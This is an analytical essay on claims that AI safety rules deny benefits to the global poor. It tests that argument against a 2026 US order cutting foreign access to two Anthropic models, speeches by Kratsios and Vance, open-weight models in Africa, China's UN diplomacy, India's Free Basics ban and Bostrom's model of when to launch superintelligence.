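# Claims that AI will help the global poor, and their use in arguments over AI safety rules

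## The argument from development and the premises it needs

The development argument is that an AI safety rule is wrong, or needs changing, because it would deny poor people the benefits of AI, such as medical advice where there is no doctor or a forecast that helps a farmer decide when to plant. Politicians, companies and philosophers all use it, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has made a version of it in a speech. Researchers at the Washington think tank Brookings describe it as an "implicit narrative" in which safety work delays adoption and so limits what poorer countries gain. People who use the argument rarely write out its steps, and some of the steps are much weaker than others. A rival argument, also based on the interests of the poor, is that they need strict rules more than anyone.

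A recent case shows how the argument arises. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The letter cited national security but, according to a company statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), gave no specific details of the concern. The order did not require a general shutdown (*Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, from the digital-policy project CADE), but Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The government lifted the order on 30 June, according to the trade monitor Global Trade Alert (*U.S.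 Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

An opponent of the order might describe a clinic in rural Malawi with one nurse and no doctor, where the nurse had planned to check difficult diagnoses against Fable 5, which had been public for only a few days. The opponent would object that the clinic's patients suffer because of a security worry in Washington. Although this clinic is imaginary, the order did cause resentment. Writing from Nairobi, Olang' (2026) mocked the order in *A Eulogy for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* for turning a Kenyan user into a security concern. In *Fable 5 et Mythos 5*, published on a Senegalese news site, Mohamet (2026) concluded that access to the most strategic AI can now depend on nationality.

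### The models, the countries and the rules

Fable 5 was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls, which is why it could withdraw two of them in an evening. But anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it, and no later order can recall the copies.

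A low-income country is one in the World Bank's lowest band of national income per person. Malawi and Mali are examples, and most of the others are also in sub-Saharan Africa. "Global South" is a much looser term for developing countries, including middle-income economies such as India and Brazil. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) uses it for states and institutions, and uses "Global Majority" for people and communities with a history of exploitation or marginalization, wherever they live. The breadth of "Global South" can obscure differences between poor and middle-income countries. Kenya and Senegal, where the two complaints about the June order appeared, are both one band above low income. Analysts told CNA, for *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), that wider adoption is a more immediate concern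 for India than an existential threat, but India has a large technology industry of its own, so it is unclear whether their point applies to Malawi.

Four kinds of safety measure come up again and again in this debate.

- A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations (FLOP), above which a model falls under a rule. Its purpose is to put duties on the few developers whose models might be dangerous and to spare everyone else. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) have suggested triggering the duties by a developer's total yearly spending on AI research or computing instead.
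- Licensing requires official permission before a developer trains, releases or exports a model. It exists so that someone checks for danger before the model is in anyone's hands.
- An export control limits which countries or foreign nationals may receive a technology, in order to keep it from hostile states and their agents. The June order was one.
- Restricted release means giving a model only to selected, vetted users. The purpose is to let trustworthy people, such as those who defend computer networks, use a model that its developer judges too dangerous for general use. Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations even before the government stepped in.

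Licensing in the full sense remains mostly a proposal. In 2023 the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed standards for developing and deploying models, with mechanisms to enforce them, and critics replied at length in essays such as *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). A milder proposal is the draft bill that Anthropic was circulating among American lawmakers in October 2026. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The bill would delay far fewer models than licensing would, because developers could go ahead without approval unless the government showed grounds to block them.

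### Five premises

Written out in full, the development argument needs all of the following to be true.

1. Benefit: AI brings large benefits to poor people.
2. Reach: poor people can get to it and use it.
3. Dependence: the benefits depend on the models that the rule covers.
4. Cause: the rule, and not some other obstacle, reduces or delays their access.
5. Balance: the loss outweighs the harm that the rule prevents.

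The first four premises combine roughly like factors in a product. Let B be the benefit that AI could bring to a group of people in a year, r the share of that benefit within their reach, m the share of the reachable benefit that needs a covered model, and d the share of that portion that the rule takes away. The yearly loss is then B × r × m × d, and the balance premise is that this loss is larger than the harm the rule prevents. With invented values of one tenth for r, one fifth for m and one half for d, the loss is one hundredth of B. The argument fails if a single factor is near zero, however large the promised benefit. But if B is enormous and the rule prevents almost no harm, one hundredth of B may exceed that harm.

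The most prominent official support for the benefit premise comes from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), whose main messages include the claim that AI can do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The Bank's press release, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), makes this conditional on governments acting swiftly to close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutional quality. AI tools also tend to work poorly outside the places they were built for. Anthony, Sharma and Noor report that when Tanzania's government wanted AI to help decide which roads to repair, existing algorithms fell short because their developers had trained them on smooth American and European roads. The government and its research partners had to label local images by hand and train an algorithm from scratch. In medicine, Zhuang's review of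 recent studies, *Can artificial intelligence revolutionize healthcare in the Global South?* (2025), likewise found that applications from rich countries spread to poorer ones "not without problems".

It also matters whether people mean a gain for poor countries or a smaller gap between poor and rich ones. A post published by the funder Coefficient Giving argues that advanced AI would give a country like Mali some boost to growth, but that Mali would still fall further behind, at least at first, because the leading economies would speed up more. That would be a bad result for anyone concerned about the gap between countries. The development argument would still hold, because a rule that delays a real gain for Malians harms them whatever happens to Americans.

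AI currently seems to reach few of the global poor. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) reports that 2.2 billion people are offline and that low-income countries account for less than one percent of ChatGPT use. Cost is part of the reason. According to the World Bank's data page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, many households in these countries must choose between a 5-gigabyte data package and essentials such as health care or clothing. A defender of the development argument can fairly reply that rules last for years and that internet access spreads. The argument therefore depends on the share of poor people AI can reach while a rule is in force.

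Dependence gets less attention than it deserves, given that most of the disputed rules cover only frontier models. The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers to reap [AI's] benefits," according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*. The Bank promotes what it calls small AI, meaning cheap tools for one task, adapted to local languages and needs. One such tool identifies crop diseases from photographs and does its main analysis on the phone. Many of the gains visible so far in public services come from similar predictive algorithms, such as those for weather forecasting, and a rule about frontier chatbots would not affect them.

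The imaginary clinic would also have had substitutes. Anthropic's other models remained available throughout the June order. Olang' noted that a rival American model, GPT-5.5, could do the work on computer code that had apparently alarmed the government, and that the Chinese company Zhipu launched its GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised the ban as proof that American models are unreliable. Within the week, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a new AI cooperation organisation, while the G7 countries discussed access to American models for "trusted partners". Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, saw this as two systems forming, with cheap or free models on the Chinese side.

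The argument does have a decent defense. The World Bank observes that poor countries can customize AI without spending billions because a few rich companies have already built the expensive models. If today's frontier model is the basis for a cheap tool three years from now, slowing frontier development eventually delays that tool. The dependence premise is therefore weak for an eighteen-day ban and much stronger for a long slowdown.

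The cause premise depends on what would have happened without the rule. If the clinic has no reliable electricity, lifting the order changes nothing for its patients. For people who had access in June, the order plainly caused them to lose it. But customers in Ohio lost as much as customers in Malawi, because Anthropic shut everyone out. The next order may not affect them equally. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of their users. A company with such controls could obey the next order by shutting out only foreigners.

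Disagreement over the balance premise is mostly about how dangerous AI is. Experts quoted by the broadcaster LBC warned that Mythos models in the wrong hands could speed up sophisticated cyberattacks, particularly on banks, which rely on interconnected and often decades-old systems. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, goes much further, calling the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" beside those of underregulation. If Grace is right, the premise is false for almost any rule that works, whatever the facts about clinics or phone networks. However, Anthropic maintained in June that rival models were similarly good at finding minor bugs. If so, the order prevented little harm, and even a small loss could outweigh that benefit.

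The premises concern a particular rule, so the argument can defeat one rule but not another. New York's RAISE bill is a useful contrast with the June order. The draft that the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) defended in a commentary applied only to developers that spend at least $100 million on training. It required them to write and publish a safety protocol, which takes nothing away from a nurse in Malawi. It also required "appropriate" safeguards against disasters that kill more than 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage, and that duty could delay a model if its developer had no adequate safeguards ready. The development argument therefore has some force against the second duty and almost none against the first.

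### Benefits to people who never touch AI

The examples so far involve direct benefits, where a nurse, a farmer or a teacher uses an AI tool. Benefits can also be indirect. Suppose AI helps a laboratory in Boston find a new malaria drug. A child in Mali who takes the drug benefits from AI without owning a phone. Reach then depends on the price of the drug and the state of rural health posts. Dependence becomes more plausible, since discovering drugs may well require the most capable models available. The kind of rule also matters in a new way, because an export control that cuts off users in Mali would not affect the Boston laboratory, whereas a general slowdown of frontier AI would.

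Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the optimistic case for indirect benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He suggested that some diseases might be eliminated by targeting the animals that carry them, for example by releasing mosquitoes with a bacterium that blocks transmission and spreads to other mosquitoes. That would take one or a few central actions instead of treating millions of people individually. Amodei guessed that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

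In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still expects AI to cure most major diseases in five to ten years and accepts that not building it would deprive humanity of benefits. He nevertheless calls for slower progress, because an extra year or two of work on safety could, he argues, greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. In effect, he accepts that the benefit is very large but rejects the development argument's balance premise.

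By contrast, a commentary from the policy institute CEPA suggests that faster drug discovery would bring huge benefits, so a delay due to AI regulation would do harm. It also notes that clinical trials and other drug-safety requirements apply however a drug is discovered. Those requirements, which AI rules did not create, account for much of the wait for a new drug. Still, a year lost at the discovery stage can delay every later stage by a year.

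### The mirror argument

The rival argument is about who can cope when something goes wrong. Many people who work on AI governance accept that some harmful models will slip past any regulation, and they want societies to become more resilient, meaning better able to adapt and defend themselves. The post *Will AI resilience protect developing nations* objects that most of the developing world lacks the institutions to adapt to powerful, unsecured AI by 2030. Careless release could therefore hit these countries hardest, and good defences in rich countries would not justify it. The post warns that a company thinking only of its home country might release a model that insurgents in a conflict region then use catastrophically. The same author wants the Global South to share in AI's benefits and help shape its development.

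This mirror argument holds only if the danger reaches poor countries, the rule reduces it, and the harm avoided exceeds the benefit lost. The poor internet connections that limit AI's direct benefits also limit some of its direct harms, since a hacker has little to gain from a village with no online banking. But an engineered disease, like a malaria drug, can reach people who have never seen a computer, and a country with few doctors would have a harder time containing it.

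The mirror argument may also propose the wrong remedy, even if it is right about weak institutions. According to Anthony and colleagues, the AI risks that countries in the Global South face today have less to do with system failures than with long-standing patterns of extraction, exclusion and marginalization. Their examples include contract workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines who review violent and abusive material for AI companies, often with little or no counselling. A compute threshold does not help these workers, and rules that might help them would have to come largely from their own governments. The same researchers note that these governments may worry that protecting the public will drive away investment.

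Both arguments can hold for the same country. Malawi could be harmed by a ban on a model its nurses would have used for diagnosis, and could benefit from strict vetting of a model that is mainly good at breaking into hospital computers. When one model can do both, as is increasingly true of general-purpose models, a rule cannot easily block the hacking without also blocking the diagnosis.

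## Who uses the argument, and against which rules

Michael Kratsios, head of the American delegation, gave an unusually direct official statement of the development argument at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told the governments there that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects the companies already on top and "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy." The summit was the fourth in an annual series that began in Britain with a closed meeting about AI risks, and India was the first host from the Global South.

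Kratsios mentioned few actual rules. He "totally" rejected global governance of AI, complained of an "atmosphere of fear" at forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and praised President Trump for repealing the Biden administration's diffusion framework, an export rule that had put India in a second tier of countries. The diffusion framework could have limited what countries bought, but it had already been repealed, and the UN dialogue is a place for discussion with no power to block access to AI models.

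Kratsios may mainly have been warning governments against passing strict laws of their own. He said that putting their people first does not mean giving up a country's capacity to innovate "for the self-satisfaction of technocrats." This version of the argument is more plausible, since a small software company in Kampala might well give up on a medical app if Uganda copied European paperwork requirements. But he gave no example of a country where something like this had happened.

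Safety rules also play only a small part in Kratsios's own account of why poor countries lag in adopting AI. He said the two main limits on adoption in the United States are public trust and a lack of regulatory clarity. In developing countries, the AI stack (the chips, data centres, models and applications a working system needs) is also too expensive, and too few people have the skills to deploy it. If he is right, repealing safety rules would remove neither of these extra barriers. Kratsios also said that rules safeguarding the public interest are necessary to earn trust in AI, which implies that some rules speed up adoption.

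Of the five premises, Kratsios asserted the benefit (in medicine, education and farming, among other fields) and the cause. On reach, he acknowledged that developing countries "are falling behind." He assumed dependence by urging them to adopt "best-in-class technology" quickly, without saying whether a farmer or a nurse needs the best. For the balance premise, he relied on the word "speculative" and a comparison to nuclear power, which he said the world had left unrealised for decades out of fear. He offered nothing to persuade a listener who thought the risks were real.

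Other parts of the summit were less hostile to safety. That same morning the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had said a new expert panel would aim to "make human control a technical reality," according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States also signed the summit's Delhi Declaration, along with China, the EU and all the other G7 countries. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) points out that the signatories called secure and trustworthy AI "foundational" to getting its economic benefits. The declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, which may explain why the United States could accept it.

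### The American offer

Kratsios offered programmes as well as objections to rules. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists a Treasury-backed fund at the World Bank to help countries overcome barriers to adoption, and new lending programmes at American agencies such as the Export-Import Bank. A Tech Prosperity Corps, part of the Peace Corps, would send technically skilled volunteers to help run AI applications in public services. A "National Champions Initiative" would include partner countries' own AI companies in American export packages. The money and the volunteers, at least, correspond to the two barriers he had named.

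All of this supports the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025. The programme invites companies to form consortia, each offering a complete package of hardware, data, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by the summer, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). On 16 November the department named the first 33 consortia. By then the programme was called the American SI Exports Program, because the administration had rebranded AI as "super intelligence."

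American diplomats will now offer the packages to foreign governments and customers from a "menu," according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). A chosen package gets faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. One of the 33 comes from Salesforce, a business software company that already supports government work in more than 30 countries. A complete package is an odd fit for a ministry that wants one cheap tool for its clinics. A second phase, open to applicants since 30 November, lets companies apply for single deals without the full stack, which may suit poorer buyers better.

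The officials who run the programme describe its purpose differently from Kratsios. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said in an April announcement from the International Trade Administration that the programme would expand exports, support "high-value U.S. jobs" and help ensure that the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, standards and values. In July another Commerce official, David Fogel, called it "a race America has to win," according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS. Officials in the same report worried that they had too few staff for the work.

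The programme could still help poor people, as companies do when they sell vaccines and phones for profit. But that depends on whether it leads to projects that would not otherwise happen. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns that the programme might merely approve deals "industry would pursue anyway." In that case, it would mostly serve customers who could already pay, few of whom are in low-income countries.

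The same administration's aid budget also shows how it treats access when no AI rule is at stake. In March 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the government was cancelling 83 percent of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency, and that July the agency stopped delivering aid. Its programmes had paid for clinics, medicines and health workers in many of the countries where AI diagnosis is supposed to do the most good. Kratsios could still be right about AI rules, but it is hard to believe that concern for the poor explains the policy when the same government withdrew much larger and more certain benefits from them.

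The administration's record on access to AI itself is mixed. On the day it named the 33 consortia, the Commerce Department introduced licence requirements for AI chip sales to five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Four months after the New Delhi speech, an order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said the order showed that policymakers no longer valued the strategy behind the exports programme, according to 凤凰网科技's *美国AI战略的悖论* (2026), a Chinese account of an Axios story.

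### Vance in Paris

People often treat the New Delhi speech as a sequel to the one US Vice President J.D. Vance gave at the previous summit, in Paris on 11 February 2025. Kratsios credited Vance with moving the conversation "from safety to opportunity." In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry." He was much more specific than Kratsios about the rules he disliked. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its data-protection law, the GDPR, which he said had driven some small companies to block European users. He also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

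Vance based his case on innovation, free speech and American workers, and on the suspicion that big companies ask for safety rules to keep smaller rivals out. He did not make the development argument, and he never mentions developing countries or the poor in the complete *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025). A year later, Kratsios repeated the suspicion about big companies and added a point about the isolation of developing countries, speaking to an audience that included many of their governments.

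Parts of the Paris speech conflict with the interests of poor countries. Vance hoped that a workforce trained to use AI would draw companies back to the United States after they had moved jobs abroad, including to countries like India and the Philippines. He also warned governments against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian states, citing surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. There are real security reasons for the warning, but a poor government that heeded it would give up its cheapest option.

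### Companies

Technology executives often describe what AI will do for the poor, but the ones who spoke in New Delhi did not use this to oppose regulation. In his speech *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said AI could help emerging economies "leapfrog legacy gaps." He mentioned affordable AI-assisted diagnosis in El Salvador, language tools in Ghana, and forecasts that the Indian government had sent to millions of farmers. He also said governments have a vital role as regulators, "setting important rules of the road." The obstacles he described were computing infrastructure, connectivity and training, and he conceded that a good outcome is "neither guaranteed nor automatic."

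Two of the examples depend on specialized models rather than general-purpose chatbots. The Indian forecasts drew on NeuralGCM, a weather model, and Pichai's leading scientific example was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and which researchers use in work on malaria vaccines. Of the countries whose projects he described, only Uganda was in the World Bank's lowest income band at the time. Its government uses AI and satellite images to decide which areas to electrify first. Google is investing $15 billion in infrastructure in India, so it also has an interest in how Indians see it.

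In the same week, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further and said the world "urgently" needs to regulate AI. He suggested a coordinating body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (Independent on Saturday, *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation*, 2026). He also said that AI must be democratised to avoid dangerous centralisation (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). He therefore treated wide access as partly a safety measure and saw no conflict between it and a global regulator. The American delegation rejected global governance the next day.

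OpenAI has a reasonably good record of supporting access to AI even when it has no rule to fight. Altman wrote before the summit that the company offers free tools so that people can use them whatever their income, and that India has 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, in Eastern Mirror's *India has all ingredients to lead in AI* (2026). OpenAI also sold a cheaper subscription in India, then made it free there for a year. It has an obvious commercial motive, since India is its second-largest market, but users get the product either way. The offer does not lower the cost of data, though.

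Companies that fight a rule tend to use arguments other than helping the global poor. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published a detailed attack on the diffusion framework. He complained that it put friends of the United States, such as Switzerland, Poland, India and Saudi Arabia, in a second tier with limits on AI chips, and predicted that customers there would turn to China. The chipmaker Nvidia likewise said the framework would squander America's technological lead. Smith later told the Senate that the United States must win a race to spread its technology as well as a race to invent it, according to *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026). These claims about market share might imply better access for a poor country such as Malawi, but neither company made that argument.

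### Open-weight models

The development argument comes more naturally to advocates of open-weight models, because users can run these models without paying the developer. *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, a July 2024 essay by Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, urged governments to support open models, arguing in part that more people around the world would then share in AI's benefits and that power would not be concentrated in a few companies. Advocates use the argument against rules that would make developers liable for what others do with a downloaded model, or that would require controls nobody can enforce once the weights are public.

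Even in arguments for open models, poverty is usually a secondary concern. Zuckerberg's essay has more about developers, startups and American competition with China than about poor countries. In a 2023 paper, GitHub, Hugging Face and other groups sought lighter duties for open-source developers under the EU's AI Act, mainly citing benefits to research, competition and innovation. The Act as adopted exempts many open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, but not the most capable ones, which it treats as carrying systemic risk. When California's legislature debated SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that it would hurt American universities and small companies by discouraging open releases.

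Evidence from Africa supports the open-weight case better than the evidence in most of these documents. Munga describes developers across the continent turning to Chinese open-weight models because they are affordable and easy to adapt. Developers in Uganda built a multilingual model called Sunflower on Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, then used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma cost about the same to train but needed less computing power to run. It could fit on a phone and handle speech, which matters where many people cannot read. Developers worldwide have made more than 150,000 variants of the Qwen models.

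This supports the dependence premise for open weights better than anything in Kratsios's speech does. A rule that stopped companies from publishing models like these would take away something Ugandan developers already use. But the Ugandan team chose Gemma because its models were small, and the disputed exemptions mostly concern the largest and most dangerous models. Advocates who want to extend the argument to those models, as some do, would have to show either that small models depend on the release of large ones or that developers in poor countries need the large ones directly. The first is plausible, since companies often train small models on the output of larger ones, but a company can do that in-house and publish only the small model.

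Meta's commitment to open weights turned out to be conditional. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as its models approached superintelligence, though no law required this. It may be the responsible choice, but Meta, a leading company advocate of open weights, now accepts for its own best models the kind of limit it had urged governments not to impose.

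### China at the United Nations

China's government uses the argument mostly against American restrictions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, opposes technological monopolies, unilateral coercive measures and "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus, with American support. The resolution calls for helping developing countries with training, technology and infrastructure, and for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment. It does not name the United States, but American controls on advanced chips are an obvious target of that last phrase.

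Chinese officials also present open models as a public good. At the time of the Paris summit, they were promoting open-source AI, arguing that wider access would spread its benefits worldwide, according to Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Dhanani (2026) notes in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that India and the Gulf states are also expanding what they offer the Global South, so China now has competition.

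The Chinese version combines the premise that AI will help the global poor with the claim that foreign controls cause part of the gap. It includes little about whether those controls prevent any harm. American chip controls seem to have little direct effect on poor countries, because they are aimed mainly at Chinese companies and armed forces, and a country without large data centres would buy few of the chips anyway. They could have an indirect effect. If the controls slow Alibaba down, they may also slow the next Qwen model and the tools that Ugandan developers build with it. The size of that effect depends on how much the controls slow Chinese companies and on whether others, such as Google, supply similar models instead.

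China's domestic policy is a fair test of whether it makes this argument sincerely. Since August 2023 the government has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. It also blocks many foreign services. If restrictions on AI hurt the poor, these presumably hurt poor people in rural China, but Chinese diplomats use the argument against other countries' restrictions. In China's favor, people abroad already use the open models that Beijing promotes.

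### The pause debate and the new laws

The development argument seems to be rare in the 2026 debate over pausing AI, even though a pause would delay whatever benefits are coming. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered how delay would harm people who will die in the meantime, but political opponents of a pause mostly make other arguments.

In the summer, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez were promoting a bill to ban building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* attacked the bill but did not argue that the export ban would hurt poorer countries, though that is an obvious objection. It argued instead that nuclear treaties have a poor record, that hackers already have powerful tools, and that other countries would overtake American companies.

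*Stop the AI Pause*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI), describes the human harm from delay as slower progress on strokes, cancer, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, citing evidence from the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. The forum post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares a pause to halting electricity in 1880, on the grounds that it would shut off the source of nearly all growth. This argument applies to everyone and makes no special claim for the poor.

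Supporters of regulation do not seem to regard harm to the poor as a major opposing argument either. A joint declaration published by The Elders, a group of former presidents and other senior figures, rejects three reasons for not regulating AI: that the technology moves too fast, that companies will regulate themselves, and that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. The signatories mention benefits in health care and agriculture, but do not list harm to the poor among the arguments they answer. A handful of documents is too few to show how common the argument is, and opponents of a pause may use it more often in speeches and private lobbying.

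The argument is also uncommon in disputes over actual laws. When Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, the stated reasons were that 50 different sets of rules burden companies, especially startups, and threaten American dominance. The previous month, the European Commission had proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, citing simplification, costs and European competitiveness. This is unsurprising, since legislators answer to voters at home rather than to poor people abroad. The argument appears mainly at international summits and the UN, where the audience includes governments of developing countries and the speaker often wants something from them, such as a purchase or a vote. Outside those settings, it has had little visible influence on the text of safety laws.

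### Free Basics in India

An earlier dispute over internet access shows how the argument can fare when a regulator has to decide. In February 2015 Facebook launched a service in India with the mobile operator Reliance Communications that let subscribers open a few dozen websites, including Facebook, without paying for data. They paid as usual for the rest of the internet. Facebook first called the service Internet.org, then renamed it Free Basics that September, when it also opened the platform to any developer who met its technical conditions.

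Facebook presented Free Basics as internet access for people who could not afford any. Critics replied that it gave the poor a small, Facebook-run substitute for the internet. They also said it gave Facebook an advantage over Indian competitors, since few people will pay to visit a rival when one site is free. In December 2015 India's telecoms regulator, TRAI, asked for comments on whether operators should be allowed to charge different prices for different content.

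Facebook's response was very close to today's development argument. In a *Times of India* article, Zuckerberg described Ganesh, a farmer in Maharashtra who used Free Basics to check the weather before the monsoon and look up crop prices. He asked how helping such a farmer could possibly hurt the internet. He added that half of those who first came online through Free Basics were paying for full access within 30 days. Facebook also prompted its Indian users to send the regulator, TRAI, a prepared message of support. Well over a million did, but the messages did not address the questions TRAI had asked, and it accused the company of turning the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll."

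On 8 February 2016 TRAI barred operators from charging different prices for data depending on its content, with an exception for emergencies. Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days.

That September, seven months after the ban, a new operator called Reliance Jio (a separate company from Facebook's partner) entered the market with months of free data and then very low prices, and its rivals had to follow. The average price of a gigabyte in India fell by more than nine tenths between 2014 and 2018, and hundreds of millions of people came online with access to the whole internet. The company's reasoning implied that the ban would leave people like Ganesh offline, but Jio opened a much better route to access than the one the ban had removed.

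TRAI could not have counted on Jio's arrival when it made the rule. If Jio had arrived five years later, the ban would have looked much worse, and some poor users lost a free service in February 2016 with nothing to replace it at the time. Jio's service also needed a 4G phone, which many of the poorest Indians did not own. Free Basics continued in other countries, so cheap data did not always depend on its absence. The citizen-media group Global Voices tested Free Basics in six of those countries in 2017 and found limited local-language content and a heavy tilt towards American companies' services.

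TRAI's rule concerned fair pricing, which is a different kind of issue from the dangers people attribute to frontier AI, so the case is little help in judging the balance premise. It is mostly relevant to dependence and cause. Facebook's story about Ganesh may well have been true, and weather reports and crop prices are useful to a farmer. But Facebook was defending only Free Basics, and he needed cheap data more.

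## Whether delaying AI costs poor people most

Politicians who use the development argument seldom compare the harm from delay with the danger that a rule would reduce. Nick Bostrom (2026) makes that comparison in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argues that people alive today could rationally accept a high risk of catastrophe to get superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within their lifetimes. He adds that people who are old, sick or poor should usually want it sooner than people who are comfortable. If he is right, the balance premise is much stronger than the politicians' versions suggest, at least against rules that slow the whole field.

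He starts from the fact that people will also die while AI is delayed. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for severe heart disease. A patient who refuses the operation avoids dying in surgery, but the disease will probably kill him anyway. Some critics of AI development instead compare it to Russian roulette, in which a player who walks away is safe.

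Bostrom takes a person-affecting standpoint, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal standpoint would also count everyone who might be born later, so extinction would be far worse because it would prevent all those lives. He leaves that analysis for future work, along with topics he calls "arcane," such as the moral status of digital minds.

### Launch now or never

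In the simplest version, the world either launches superintelligence today or never does. Bostrom assumes that the average person has about 40 years left without it. If the launch succeeds, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. People with that risk every year would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy whenever

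(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

This result depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the limit would fall to one third. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the limit would rise to two thirds. In comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned a reader that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" would be misleading. The figure is only the risk below which life expectancy goes up, and it does not account for who gains and who loses.

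### How long to wait

Waiting makes sense if researchers can use the time to make AI safer. In Bostrom's next model, their work reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year, while about 2.5 percent of people die each year. Suppose the risk is 20 percent today and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes about 2 percentage points of risk. In that year, 2.5 percent of the population dies, but a fifth of those people would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the net loss is about 2 percent. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only 8.1 months.

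The general formula for the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p₀ is the risk today, r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. Very fast progress also favours an early launch, because the work is soon done. The best delay is longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

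Launching after the best delay can still be very dangerous. In the 20 percent example, a launch at the time the formula gives has a nearly 19 percent chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom then adds three refinements. A discount rate makes future years count for less, which shrinks the value of living for centuries but barely changes the cost of dying soon. It therefore usually lengthens the delay. A better quality of life after the launch shortens it. Finally, ten more years may matter less to someone who would already live to 1,390 than to someone who would otherwise die at 30, and that makes people more cautious. The forum version gives these results when safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year:

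| Risk today | Counting life-years only | With a 3% discount rate | Discounted, with later life twice as good | The same, with extra years worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay |
| 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | no delay | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
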